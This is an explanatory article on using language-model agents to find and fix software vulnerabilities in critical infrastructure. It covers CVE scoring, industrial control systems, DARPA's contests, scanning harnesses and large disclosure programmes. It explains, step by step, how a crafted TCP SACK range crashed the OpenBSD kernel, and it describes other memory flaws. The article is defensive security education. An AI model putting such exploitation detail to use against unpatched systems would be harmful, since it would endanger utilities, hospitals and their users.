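# Using frontier AI models to find security vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure software before attackers do

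## Which software do essential services run on, and how do its flaws become dangerous?

In AI-assisted vulnerability discovery, people use large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to search software for mistakes so that they can be repaired before attackers exploit them. Researchers first had some success with it in 2024. Companies and governments have done it at scale since April 2026, with much of their attention on critical infrastructure, meaning the electricity, water, healthcare and telephone services that a country cannot go without for long.

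### One invented flaw

Suppose a program at a pumping station receives messages from a sensor that measures the water level in a tank. Each message starts with a number giving its length, followed by the reading. The programmer reserved memory for 16 characters, because the sensor never sends more, and wrote the program to copy as many characters as that number specifies. This works for years, but anyone else who can send the program a message can specify 200 characters, and the program will copy all 200, overwriting whatever lies next to the reserved space in memory. The program will most likely crash. In a bad case, the overwritten memory holds values that determine which instructions the computer runs next, so the sender can choose those instructions.

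The missing check on length is a vulnerability, or flaw. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) defines a vulnerability as one or more weaknesses in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality (the secrecy of data), integrity (its correctness) or availability (the system's staying in service). If the program only rounded the water level badly, with no effect on security, that would be a bug but not a vulnerability.

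The overlong message is an exploit, an input that uses the flaw to cause harm or gain access. The program's maintainer is whoever is responsible for it, which may be a company with a security department or one volunteer working in their spare time. Until the maintainer learns of the flaw, it is a zero-day and has no fix. The fix, or patch, could be a single line that rejects any message with an announced length over 16. Real fixes can be just as small. *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw that sat in the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, for more than four years and was fixed by changing one line.

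When the flaw becomes public, it normally gets a CVE record, an entry with a unique number in an international list, so that the utility, the manufacturer and a government agency can be sure they mean the same flaw. The CVE Program authorises other organisations to assign the numbers, many of them suppliers of the affected products. The record usually comes with a severity score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. On version 3.0 of that scale, the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) counts scores up to 3.9 as low, 4.0 to 6.9 as medium, 7.0 to 8.9 as high and 9.0 upwards as critical. The invented flaw would score near the top if anybody on the internet could send the message without a password, and much lower if the attacker had to plug in a cable at the pumping station. The base score doesn't account for where the software is used, so the same flaw gets the same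 score in a garden weather station as in a city's water supply.

### From the pump to the office

In a water utility, sensors, pumps and valves connect to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small, rugged computer that continuously reads its inputs, calculates its outputs and sets them. If a tank is low, the controller starts the pump, then stops it when the sensor reports that the water has risen enough. The manufacturer writes the software inside the controller, called firmware, and the utility seldom changes it.

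Control room staff supervise dozens of these sites through SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), the software that collects and displays readings, raises alarms and sends operators' commands to the controllers. Controllers and SCADA are both operational technology (OT), which the US standards agency NIST defines as programmable systems that interact with the physical environment or manage devices that do. According to NIST, OT is used in every sector that the US government lists as critical infrastructure.

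SCADA usually runs on a commercial operating system such as Windows. The office network next to it handles email, billing and maintenance planning, and looks like any other company's. All of these programs contain open-source components, code that anyone may read and reuse, for common tasks such as encrypting connections, transferring files and keeping logs.

The other three services have much the same build. They differ mainly in their specialised applications and their devices.

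| Service | Specialised applications | Devices with firmware |
|---|---|---|
| Water utility | SCADA, laboratory records, billing | Pump and valve controllers, level and chlorine sensors |
| Power company | SCADA, distributed control systems inside power stations, energy management systems for the grid | Substation controllers, protective relays, smart meters |
| Hospital | Patient records, image archives, laboratory systems | Infusion pumps, bedside monitors, scanners |
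| Telephone network | Subscriber databases, call routing, billing | Base stations, routers, switches |

A lot of this code is old. Power Magazine's *Project Glasswing* describes substations and control rooms that run software from years or decades ago, when few designers had attackers in mind. It also notes that outside vendors maintain much of this software, so a power company cannot simply fix it on its own.

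For a long time, isolation made up for some of this. OT ran on special hardware, with its own protocols and no link to the outside. NIST recounts that owners later connected it to business systems and remote access, and built it from standard computers, operating systems and network protocols. This made OT cheaper and more capable, but also gave it the weaknesses of office computing. Unlike an intruder in an office network, one in an OT network could change commands or alarm thresholds, feed false readings to the operators, or interfere with the systems that protect equipment and people. Office security tends to start with secrecy, while OT owners typically put integrity and availability first and treat safety as an overarching priority. Even a crash, the mild outcome of the invented flaw, can therefore be a serious event in a plant.

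### Why one flaw can reach all four services

Now suppose that the code with the missing check is a free component for reading sensor messages, rather than a program for one pumping station. A water utility's SCADA vendor builds it into a product, as do a firm that makes substation equipment, another that collects data from bedside monitors, and a third that tracks battery temperatures at mobile phone masts. The programmer's one mistake is now in all four services. None of the four customers chose the component, and they may not know they have it, since it can be buried inside another component of the product they bought.

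Log4j is a free component that writes log entries for Java programs. A flaw discovered in 2021, named Log4Shell, let outsiders run their own code on a server without logging in, by getting Log4j to log text of a certain form. Bajaj and colleagues report that the flaw affected some 17,000 Java packages. They also describe exploitable flaws in a Bluetooth component used in more than a billion connected devices and 350 million cars.

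The August 2025 final of a contest in automatic flaw-finding, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, provides a rough list of the components that matter most. The organisers selected open-source projects, starting from those important to infrastructure and healthcare. *SoK*, a survey paper by Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), lists the selection, which includes curl, which transfers data over networks; OpenSSL, which encrypts connections; FreeRTOS and lwIP, an operating system and a networking component for very small devices; Log4j; and dcm4che, which handles medical images. Size is no guide to importance here, since Log4j has about 54,000 lines of code and Wireshark, a tool for inspecting network traffic that is also on the list, has 4.9 million.

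A system that contains the component is not necessarily in danger. If the monitor at the phone mast accepts messages only over a short cable inside a locked cabinet, an outsider cannot send the long one. Joyce (2026), in *Testimony of Sandra Joyce*, told a US House subcommittee on behalf of Google that a flaw poses less immediate risk when an attacker cannot reach it. A count of affected products therefore gives an upper limit on the exposure, and finding the actual exposure takes work at each site.

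### The life of a flaw

When a programmer introduces a flaw, it usually has no effect at first. The sensor component might run for ten years before anyone sends it a message long enough to trigger the flaw. Attackers don't exploit it during that time because nobody knows it exists.

If an attacker finds the flaw first, they can use it against every reachable installation, while the maintainer has no reason to write a fix and the utility has nothing to install. *SoK*, a review led by NIST researchers (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), cites a measurement that zero-day attacks went on for an average of 312 days before the flaw became public. That measurement dates from before language models were used to find flaws.

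When a security researcher, one of the maintainer's own engineers, or someone running a model on the maintainer's behalf finds a flaw, they first prove that it is real, usually with an input that triggers it, and then report it privately. Under this practice, called coordinated disclosure, the maintainer gets a fixed period, commonly 90 days, before the finder publishes the details. The maintainer triages the report by checking whether the flaw is real, how serious it is and whether it is already known, then writes a fix and tests it. Testing matters because a fix can be incomplete. In one study that Lbath and colleagues cite, about 7% of 4,080 security fixes failed to remove the whole vulnerability.

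During these weeks, an attacker gains only if the secret leaks or he finds the same flaw himself. The arrangement depends on such rediscovery being rare, and there is some support for this in an estimate that outsiders rediscover about 5.7% of privately held zero-days in a year. It is far from clear that the estimate still holds when many people can use similar models to search the same code.

Once the maintainer releases the fix, each machine is protected only when the fix is installed on it. Meanwhile, attackers can compare the old and new versions to find the mistake and exploit it on machines that haven't been updated. With the invented flaw, the new line that checks for 16 characters shows them where to look. After the maintainer of the sensor component releases a corrected version, the equipment manufacturer has to build it into new firmware, and the utility has to test that firmware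 and install it. The delay between the fix's release and its installation is called the patch gap. Even in ordinary companies, a fix for desktop software can take more than six months to reach 90% of the machines, and in substations, according to Power Magazine, the work often has to wait for a planned outage.

### From hand search to language models

Before language models, there were three main ways to find a flaw. In a manual audit, an expert reads the code looking for mistakes, which can uncover very subtle ones but is slow. Fuzzing runs a program with a huge number of varied inputs to find ones that crash it. It would probably find the invented flaw within minutes if somebody had set it up to send inputs to that function. Static analysis examines code without running it, for example by tracing data from the network to the places where it could do damage. It tends to flag safe code too,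 so people have to sort out the false alarms.

In 2016, DARPA tried to automate both finding and repairing software flaws. In its Cyber Grand Challenge, seven machines attacked one another's software and repaired their own for almost ten hours without human control. Mayhem, built by a Pittsburgh team, won. DARPA's *"Mayhem" Declared Preliminary Winner of Historic Cyber Grand Challenge* (2016) called the normal practice of the time "effectively artisanal" and cited Heartbleed, a flaw that went undiscovered for nearly two and a half years and left an estimated half a million secure servers open to theft. The machines had worked on software made for the event, running on a special operating system, so the contest showed that automation could work, but not that it worked on the programs a power company uses.

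The successor was the AI Cyber Challenge, which DARPA ran from 2023 to 2025 using real open-source projects and language models from the leading AI companies. DARPA (2024) reported that at the semifinal in August 2024, the entrants' systems found 22 flaws that the organisers had planted, and patched 15 of them. The systems also found one flaw that nobody had planted, in SQLite, a very widely used database program.

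That find led Google's researchers to choose SQLite to test their own system, Big Sleep. They gave it recent changes to the SQLite code and asked it to look for related mistakes that the changes had not fixed. This is easier than an open-ended search, because a past bug suggests where a similar one may be. In October 2024 Big Sleep found one. SQLite numbers the columns of a table but also uses −1 as a special marker. One function treated the marker as an ordinary column number and wrote to memory just outside its own space, much as in the invented flaw. The developers fixed the mistake the same day, before it had reached an official release. Google Project Zero (2024), the company's team of flaw hunters, believed this was the first public case of an AI agent finding an unknown, exploitable memory flaw in widely used software. Existing fuzzing set-ups had missed it, partly because they left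 out the affected code or tested an old version of it, and a new attempt of 150 processor-hours missed it too. The team still thought that a fuzzer built for the target would probably do at least as well as Big Sleep.

The final of DARPA's contest, in August 2025, was a much larger trial. Seven systems ran for about 143 hours without human help, each with $85,000 of computing and $50,000 of credit for language models. The organisers wanted repairs more than discoveries, so a patch earned up to six points and proof of a flaw at most two. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems together found 54 of 63 planted flaws (86%, against 37% at the semifinal) and patched 43 (68%, against 25%). Some older accounts give 70 planted flaws, a count DARPA later corrected. The systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted and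 supplied 11 patches for such flaws.

I would not read the 86% as the share of flaws that such a system would find in a hospital's software.

It combines the work of seven teams. The organisers made most of the planted flaws by hand, modelling them on old ones. Zhang and colleagues explain that each scored project also came with ready-made entry points for test inputs, which someone normally has to build. The 18 unplanted flaws are better evidence because they were in code that people already used.

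Other discoveries in 2025 used much simpler setups. IBM cites Sean Heelan, who used OpenAI's o3 model to find a previously unknown flaw in the Linux kernel's file-sharing code. His hundred runs cost about $116 in total. According to Lbath and colleagues, by October 2025 AI agents had found, confirmed and patched flaws in real software without human intervention.

The models that made the subject famous came later. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, and it gave only selected partners access to the model, through a programme named Project Glasswing. OpenAI runs a separate scheme for vetted defenders. Chris Meserole, who heads the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, told the same hearing as Joyce that the new models were roughly in line with earlier trends. Both companies are members of his organisation,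 but the dates support his claim, at least on the models' abilities.

Lbath and colleagues counted 39,638 new CVE records from January to October 2025 and 89,749 in the same months of 2026. The monthly figure rose from 4,302 in January 2026 to 16,949 in October. Fewer than 3% of the 2026 records name an AI system as the finder. The true share found by AI is probably higher because most records name no tool, but nobody yet knows by how much.

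## How does a language model find a vulnerability?

Serious searches for vulnerabilities use an agent instead of asking a chatbot what is wrong with a piece of code. The chatbot's answer comes from a single reading, and nothing in it shows whether it is true. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo et al., 2026) explains that a bare model takes one prompt and returns one response, while an agent works in a loop, choosing an action such as running a tool and using the result to choose the next one. The model only produces text, so a program around it, called the harness, carries out the actions and passes back the results.

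### A scan from start to finish

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, April 2026) describes the surprisingly simple harness that Anthropic used to test the model. The invented pumping-station program, which lacks a check on message length, can illustrate how the harness works.

The researchers first put the program and its source code into a container, an environment with no connection to the internet or to other systems. An agent can run, alter and crash the program there without harming anyone.

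Next, the model ranks every file in the project from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to hold an interesting flaw. A file that only lists constants, such as the heights of the tanks, would get a 1. The file that reads the sensor messages would get a 5 because it handles data from outside. A file that checks passwords would also get a 5. The harness starts with the 5s and works down.

Each agent gets one file to concentrate on. Otherwise, many copies of the same model would keep finding the same mistake, perhaps hundreds of times. Splitting the work by file also lets many agents work at once. Their prompt is a paragraph that amounts to "Please find a security vulnerability in this program."

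Suppose an agent gets the file that reads sensor messages. It sees that the copying code relies on the length given in the message, and hypothesizes that a message specifying more than 16 characters will overrun the reserved memory. This could be wrong, since another function may already reject long messages, so the agent runs the program and sends it a long message. If nothing happens, it can add lines that print intermediate values, or use a debugger, a tool that pauses the program and shows the contents of its memory. Then it revises or drops the hypothesis. At the end, it either states that it found no flaw or writes a report with an input that triggers the flaw and the steps to reproduce it.

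Finally, a new agent gets the report and the question "Can you please confirm if it's real and interesting?" The word "interesting" matters because a real flaw can affect only one user in a million, under unusual settings. Human experts then check the most serious reports before anything goes to a maintainer.

This last filter discards some real findings. Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026), in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, measured a similar step, in which 24 combinations of model and harness software each re-judged their own reports. The models explicitly rejected 1,232 reports. Later review classed 680 of those as real, though some duplicated reports the models had kept. With duplicates removed, the models kept 3,979 real findings and discarded 455, or about one in ten.

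A model also doesn't find everything it can in one pass over the code. In the same study, an average run found between 68% and 91% of what the same model found in two runs. Anthropic's researchers ran their harness about a thousand times on the OpenBSD operating system alone. A later public version, the *Defending Code Reference Harness*, begins with a survey of the target and ends with a patch, but the search in between follows the same pattern.

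### Why memory errors are easy to confirm

A model can describe a flaw that does not exist, in convincing detail. With memory errors, fortunately, a machine can settle the matter.

Most operating systems and browsers rely heavily on C and C++, languages that let a program write to almost any memory address it calculates. When the pumping station program copies a 17th character into a space for 16, the extra character lands in a neighbouring byte. There may be no visible effect until something else uses that byte, which might be much later or never. A sanitizer is a tool that exposes such errors by adding checks to a program when a developer compiles it (translates the source code into machine instructions). The best known, AddressSanitizer, records which memory the program may use, stops the program at the first access outside it, and reports where this happened. The 17th character now causes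 an immediate crash, which distinguishes a real flaw from an imaginary one.

Carlini and colleagues say this separates real memory errors from hallucinations perfectly. They sent the makers of the Firefox browser 112 bugs found by an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, and all of them were real.

It is safer still not to rely on the agent's own report of success. *Revelio* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness from the University of California, Berkeley, that reruns the agent's input in a fresh process and reads the sanitizer's report itself. This catches an agent that has misread a log or mistaken an old crash for a new one. The harness also accepts only inputs that enter through one of the program's existing test entry points, which stand in for data from outside. An agent can always crash a program by calling an internal function in a way its programmers never allowed, so such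 a crash is little evidence of a vulnerability.

A crash proves that there is a bug, but someone still has to decide whether to report it as a vulnerability. In seven open-source projects, Revelio found 16 cases in which a program tried to use a null pointer, an address of zero that points to nothing. Hou and colleagues reported these as ordinary bugs because such errors have no serious security impact in most programs.

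It can also be hard to tell which flaw a crash comes from. *SEC-bench Pro* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in a test built from 344 known flaws in two browser engines and the Linux kernel. The usual rule is that an input counts if it crashes the vulnerable version of the program and not the repaired one. But an agent may find another route to the same mistake, one that the developers' fix left open. Its input then crashes both versions, and the rule wrongly rejects it. Lee and colleagues instead ran every input on the vulnerable, repaired and latest versions and had a language model judge the results. On the cases they studied, 99.1% of the inputs the model accepted were correct, and it accepted 97.2% of the correct ones.

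### The 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD

OpenBSD has a reputation for security, and people use it to run firewalls. The oldest flaw that Mythos Preview had found by April 2026 was in OpenBSD's handling of TCP, the protocol that carries most web pages and email.

Under TCP, computer A numbers the data it sends and computer B acknowledges what has arrived. At first, B could only acknowledge an unbroken run of data from the start, so if one piece went missing, A would also resend later pieces that B already had. Selective acknowledgement (SACK), an extension proposed in October 1996, lets B acknowledge separate ranges. OpenBSD added it in 1998.

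Suppose A runs OpenBSD and has sent bytes 1 to 30, and B has acknowledged 1 to 9 and 15 to 20. A keeps a list of holes, the ranges that B has skipped, which here contains only 10 to 14. When another acknowledgement arrives, A goes through the list, shrinking any hole that the new range partly covers and deleting any that it fully covers. A then checks whether the new range starts above 20, the highest byte acknowledged so far. If B acknowledges 25 to 28, bytes 21 to 24 are a new hole, and A adds it to the end of the list.

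The code had two weaknesses. First, it checked that the end of an acknowledged range lay within the data A had sent, but did not check the start. The missing check is normally harmless, because acknowledging bytes −5 to 10 has the same effect as acknowledging 1 to 10. Second, the code attached new holes to the list without checking that the list still had an entry to attach them to.

That assumption fails if one acknowledgement deletes the only hole and also creates a new one. This looks impossible, because the range would have to start at 10 or below to delete the hole and above 20 to create a new one, and no ordinary number is both.

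TCP's numbers have only 32 bits, though, so after about 4.3 billion they start again from zero. The same thing happens with 8-bit numbers, which run from 0 to 255 and are easier to follow. Once the count has wrapped round, byte 3 comes after byte 250, but a plain comparison would put it first. OpenBSD therefore subtracted one number from the other and checked the sign of the result. In 8 bits, results from 0 to 127 keep their value, while 128 to 255 represent −128 to −1. Subtracting 250 from 3 gives −247, which wraps round to 9. This is positive, so OpenBSD correctly placed byte 3 after byte 250.

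This works as long as the two numbers are less than half the range apart, as they always are in genuine traffic. But nothing checked the start of the acknowledged range, so a hostile sender could put it anywhere. Take 140:

- 140 − 10 = 130, which in 8 bits stands for −126. The result is negative, so 140 counts as below 10.
- 140 − 20 = 120, which is positive. So 140 also counts as above 20.

Now suppose an acknowledgement arrives for a range that starts at 140 and ends at 25. The end is within the 30 bytes that A has sent, so the range passes the check. Its start counts as below 10 and its end is beyond 14, so A deletes the hole, which leaves the list empty. Its start also counts as above 20, so A tries to attach a new hole to the last entry in the list. Because the list is empty, the kernel writes through a null pointer and the whole machine crashes. Hou and colleagues would probably have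 filed the same error in an image library as an ordinary bug, but it is serious here because the kernel runs everything else.

In this 8-bit version, ten starting values, 138 to 147, have the fatal property, one for each step between 10 and 20. With 32-bit numbers and a distance of 4,000 bytes instead of 10, about one random value in a million would have it, and that value would trigger the flaw only when the list holds exactly one hole. This helps explain why random testing missed the flaw.

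OpenBSD (2026) released a fix for version 7.7 on 25 March, with a one-line explanation that packets with invalid SACK options could crash the kernel. It released the same fix for version 7.8 that day, nearly two weeks before Anthropic described the flaw. Administrators who used these source patches had to rebuild and reinstall the kernel.

### What fuzzing missed in FFmpeg

FFmpeg is a library for encoding and decoding video, and one of the most thoroughly tested programs in the world. Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old flaw in its code for H.264, a common video format. According to Anthropic's announcement of Project Glasswing, automated testing tools had run the faulty line five million times without catching the problem.

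H.264 divides each frame into slices. FFmpeg keeps a table of which slice each small block of the picture belongs to. The table's entries are 16-bit, so they go up to 65,535, a value FFmpeg also uses as a marker for "no slice here". The counter that numbers the slices isn't limited to 16 bits. Real videos have a handful of slices per frame, but in a frame with 65,536, one slice has the same number as the marker. The decoder then treats a block that doesn't exist as a neighbour in the same slice and writes outside its memory. The flaw that Google's Big Sleep found in SQLite came from much the same confusion between a marker and an ordinary value.

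The line is therefore correct for almost every value, and those five million runs evidently never executed it with the one bad slice number. Many fuzzers keep and vary the inputs that reach new code. A video with 40,000 slices may reach no code that a video with four does not, so this method does little to steer a fuzzer towards 65,536. A model that reads the code can consider the table, the counter and the marker together and work out when the counter will match the marker. Carlini and colleagues did not rate the flaw as critical because it lets an attacker write only a few bytes and would be difficult to turn into a working attack.

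XNU, the core of Apple's operating systems, had another flaw that was easier to spot by reading the code than to trigger. According to a comment in the source code, a piece of memory should be reused if it was large enough, but the line below had the size check backwards. Bajaj and colleagues report that the mistake was in released versions from September 2023 to March 2026. To trigger it, a fuzzer would have needed a set-up that called one particular function with several buffer sizes while also controlling the incoming network data.

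The two methods can also work together. The Linux flaw that a one-line fix removed after more than four years occurs only when one part of the kernel sends data while another changes the network configuration, within a very short interval. A fuzzer gets no feedback that it is getting closer until the crash happens. Bajaj and colleagues had an agent identify the functions involved on both sides, then directed a fuzzer to concentrate on them. The crash report did not show the cause, which the agent worked out only after several hours and many failed attempts.

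### Flaws that crash nothing

Suppose a certain odd request to the control room software's login page brings up the operator's screen without a password. The program runs normally, with no memory error for a sanitizer to detect. The mistake is that the code doesn't do what its owner wanted.

Cryptographic code has the same difficulty. A library that accepts a forged certificate, the digital document by which a server proves its identity, runs as smoothly as one that rejects it. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview found weaknesses of this sort in the world's most widely used cryptography libraries, all in how programmers had implemented the methods rather than in the mathematics, and that it also found ways for outsiders to make themselves administrators of web applications. They think the model reliably recognises what code is supposed to do, but concede that they don't have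 the near-perfect check for these flaws that they have for memory errors. In April 2026 outsiders could not judge the web findings, because none of the disclosed flaws had been fixed and the team had published no details.

A vulnerability report can be false even when it comes with a working demonstration. Bajaj and colleagues used agents on about 25 web applications and got more than 200 reports, each with a demonstration that the agents had run on their own copy of the application. A further round of triage by agents halved the number. People then reviewed the remaining reports and found that many were still false. In one case, an automatic process could be made to reveal passwords for other systems, but only by a developer who already had the organisation's credentials. In another, an agent reported that one user could access another's data, but it had missed that the application's rules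 gave both users access to that data.

One way around this is to write the rule as a test, for example that nobody without a password may reach the operator's screen, and have the program stop whenever something breaks the rule. Bajaj and colleagues think agents are promising at writing such tests for each application. The tests would act as something like a sanitizer for logic flaws, but only if the rule is right, and the agent in the shared-data case would have written the wrong rule.

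### Larger harnesses

Anthropic's harness leaves most decisions to a very strong model. TitanCA, built by Singapore Management University and the Singapore government's technology agency, goes the other way and divides the work among several specialised components. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TitanCA*, describe four of them:

- The matcher compares each function with a database of known flaws, some 40,000 samples from one of its main sources, and a language model checks whether a resemblance is more than superficial. If the answer is yes, the function skips the other stages.
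- The filter reads whatever the matcher did not flag. It is a model trained to give reasons that actually support its verdict, and it drops functions that it considers safe.
- The inspector holds a mock trial. One agent argues that the code is vulnerable, another defends it as its author, a third summarises the arguments and a fourth gives the verdict.
- The adapter learns from false alarms in a particular organisation, whose code may have habits that the other components have not seen.

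By March 2026 the project had analysed code from more than 127,000 repositories, and maintainers had confirmed and fixed 203 zero-days it found, with 118 published CVE records. These zero-days were in open-source software, on which the team runs only the first three components.

The team first trained one model to do everything. It found a reasonable share of the flaws but produced an unmanageable number of false alarms. Later the team ran the filter and the inspector side by side, which wasted compute because the trial needs several model calls for every function. The filter uses less compute, so it now goes first.

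TitanCA's main limitation is that the version behind these results analyzes one function at a time. If a function copies a message without checking its length, the function that called it may have already checked it, but this version cannot detect that. It also reaches its verdict by argument, without running the program. The second phase, which began in March 2026, is meant to look beyond single functions.

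Bajaj and colleagues also favour breaking up the work. Their agents first survey the target, then choose which parts and which kinds of mistake to concentrate on, form hypotheses and test them, and report or fix what is left. For XNU, they wrote a separate prompt for every pairing of a module with a kind of mistake. They conclude in their October 2026 paper that agents do best in such a structured workflow. They found about 200 distinct crashes in the Linux kernel, more than 20 of which have CVE numbers. On device firmware, they found that just asking for vulnerabilities was much less effective and often produced guesses. Their conclusion rests on experience, though. They did not run the same model on the same code with and without the workflow, so we can't tell from their results how much the structure contributed.

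Hou and colleagues tested one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, in four set-ups. The first was a bare prompt. The second gave the model written instructions to form hypotheses and then confirm them. In the third, the model also had to list its hypotheses before testing any. The fourth was the Revelio harness, whose code forces the model to go through every file, separates forming hypotheses from confirming them, and accepts only findings that a sanitizer confirms.

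| Set-up | Real flaws found | Share of known flaws found | False reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare prompt | 6 | 60% | 33% |
| Procedure described in the prompt | 7 | 60% | 22% |
| Written list of hypotheses as well | 11 | 60% | 31% |
| Procedure enforced by the harness | 14 | 80% | 0% |

Better instructions helped the model find more flaws, but did not raise the share of known flaws it found and barely reduced its false reports. Enforcing the procedure improved both. The numbers are small, and Revelio had zero false reports almost by definition, since it reports only what the sanitizer has confirmed. The rise from 11 flaws to 14 is more interesting, because a strict filter alone could only have lowered that count.

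In a larger comparison on 100 projects, Revelio found 175 flaws using two of Anthropic's cheaper models. Claude Code, a general coding agent, found 55 with the stronger Opus 4.7, and OpenAI's Codex found 39 with GPT-5.5. All three were told which file to look in, which made the task easier than a real search. Claude Code was also at a disadvantage because it refused some of the tasks and part of its score comes from the older Opus 4.6.

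Whether the harness matters more than the model depends on which model is used. Galea Curmi and Wilde tested four models on a real program whose flaws were not public and which had about 150 relevant files. They kept the stages of the scan fixed and changed only what each model was told. Each model got a minimal prompt, then a detailed one with categories of flaws and advice on avoiding false alarms, and then the detailed prompt with a call graph. A call graph maps which functions call which and how data moves between them. The table gives the confirmed security flaws per run, averaged over two runs.

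| Model | Minimal prompt | Detailed prompt | Detailed prompt and call graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (frontier) | 80.0 | 86.5 | 80.0 |
| Composer-2.5 (strong and cheap) | 72.5 | 91.5 | 87.0 |
| GLM-5.1 (mid-range, open-weight) | 30.5 | 71.5 | 42.0 |
| Gemma-4-31B (small, open-weight) | 13.0 | 21.0 | 25.5 |

The detailed prompt more than doubled GLM's findings but hardly changed GPT-5.5's. Adding the call graph helped only the smallest model and made GLM much worse. The exact figures are not very reliable, because there were only two runs each and a model's count could change by a third between runs. Still, the pattern explains how Anthropic can get such good results with a one-paragraph prompt. It also fits a test in which Anthropic gave different models the same task. On about 7,000 entry points in open-source projects, Opus 4.6 caused 150 to 175 crashes of the mildest grade and about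 100 of the next, while Mythos Preview caused 595 in the two grades combined.

This is consistent with Hou and colleagues' finding that instructions alone achieved little. In Galea Curmi and Wilde's study, every model already had the enforced procedure, because even the minimal prompt ran inside a harness that chose the files and made the model recheck its reports.

No single model found every flaw. Across all 24 combinations, the study confirmed 265 security flaws in that program. The best combination found 160 of them in two runs, and 38 turned up with only one model. A water company's software supplier that scans its code once with one model will probably miss many flaws, whichever model it picks.

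### When there is no source code

Many suppliers of industrial software and devices provide only the compiled program, which lacks most of what helps a reader understand the code. The pumping station program's source code might have a variable called `message_length` and a comment about the 16-character limit. The compiled version has instructions that move numbers between addresses. It usually lacks the names, the comments and the type of each value, which would show whether a number is a length, a temperature or the address of something else.

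A decompiler turns a program's machine instructions back into something like source code. Anthropic's researchers had Mythos Preview do this reconstruction itself. They then gave it the reconstructed code and the original program, told it to check against the original where appropriate, and ran the same kind of scan as before. Carlini and colleagues report that the model found flaws this way in closed-source browsers and operating systems, and in smartphone firmware.

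Bajaj and colleagues describe the losses in more detail, drawing on their work on Windows drivers, the small programs that let Windows control hardware. They found that models did poorly on compiled code until a decompiler had made it more readable. However, in one accidental test on an Apple driver, the decompiler was not running and the model found problems anyway with a simpler tool. Wrong data types were especially harmful. If the decompiler mistakes the address of a structured record for the address of a plain number, every later use of it looks suspicious, and the agent reports flaws that aren't there. The team got better results by recovering types across the whole program and having a model give functions and variables sensible names. It also helped to have the agent describe the driver's purpose before examining the details, because otherwise it tended to fix on patterns that occur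 everywhere in decompiled code.

Even so, most of the hypotheses about drivers were false, and they were also harder to check. Sanitizers normally add their checks during compilation, which requires the source code. Running someone else's driver in a test environment is also difficult, so Bajaj and colleagues used symbolic execution, which follows a path through the code with unknowns in place of actual values and calculates whether any input could lead to the error. To keep this manageable, they limited it to three layers of function calls. Symbolic execution removed many false hypotheses, such as those where the agent had overlooked a length check in another function. However, it rarely produced an input that triggered a flaw, and people still had to sort through the remaining hypotheses.

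Firmware often contains old copies of open-source components, which gives an agent a shortcut. It can identify a component, study its public source code and then check whether the flawed part is present and reachable in the device. Confirming the result may require physical equipment. In one scan, an agent reported that a device used blank keys to encrypt its Bluetooth connection. To test this, it asked the researchers to buy a Bluetooth sniffer, which records radio traffic, and suggested brands and models. The recording showed that the device did not encrypt the traffic and never used the code with the blank keys, so the agent withdrew its finding.

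## What have the large scanning programmes found?

The best-known figure comes from Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for selected users of Claude Mythos Preview. In a May 2026 update, about six weeks after the launch, Anthropic reported that roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity.

### Anthropic's partners and its own scans

The partners mostly search software that they build or run themselves. Those named in Anthropic's launch announcement include Amazon Web Services, Apple, Cisco, Google, Microsoft, Palo Alto Networks and the Linux Foundation, so the code includes operating systems, browsers, cloud services and network equipment that most utilities and hospitals depend on somewhere in their systems.

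Outsiders can't check the figure of 10,000. Anthropic published no list by partner or product, because the details would have helped attackers before users had fixes, and it did not explain who rated the severity. It gave a few examples. Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing the model, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. The Firefox count is better evidence because the browser is open source, so anyone can study the fixes.

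The figure also provides little evidence about specialised software for essential services. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 more organisations were joining, and listed power, water, healthcare and communications among the industries that the first group had not covered well. The 10,000 flaws were found before those organisations joined.

Anthropic also scans open-source projects itself and keeps separate totals for this work. By May, it had scanned more than 1,000 projects and collected 23,019 candidate findings, 6,202 of which the model rated high or critical. Its public dashboard (Anthropic, 2026) showed 37,966 candidates on 2 November. Outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376 of them and judged most of those to be real. Anthropic had reported 5,087 findings to 680 projects, including 3,225 without outside review.

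The dashboard includes a ledger with 7,349 entries. Each starts as a hash, a string of characters calculated from the text of the finding. Nobody can work back from the hash to the text, but once Anthropic publishes the text, anyone can recalculate the hash to check that Anthropic hasn't changed the finding since recording it. A matching hash doesn't prove that the finding was right.

Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, reviewed the ledger in November. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), he counted 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn entries, which leaves 5,276. Only 217 of those were publicly fixed, and he called the findings "underwhelming". Comparing the 217 fixes with the 37,966 candidates is a bit unfair, because most candidates are still waiting for review and the ledger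 omits the details of a reported flaw until its disclosure window closes. The dashboard counts 629 fixes. His analysis also excludes the partners' 10,000, which come from a different set of searches. But Garrity is right that the public can inspect only a small part of what Anthropic has announced.

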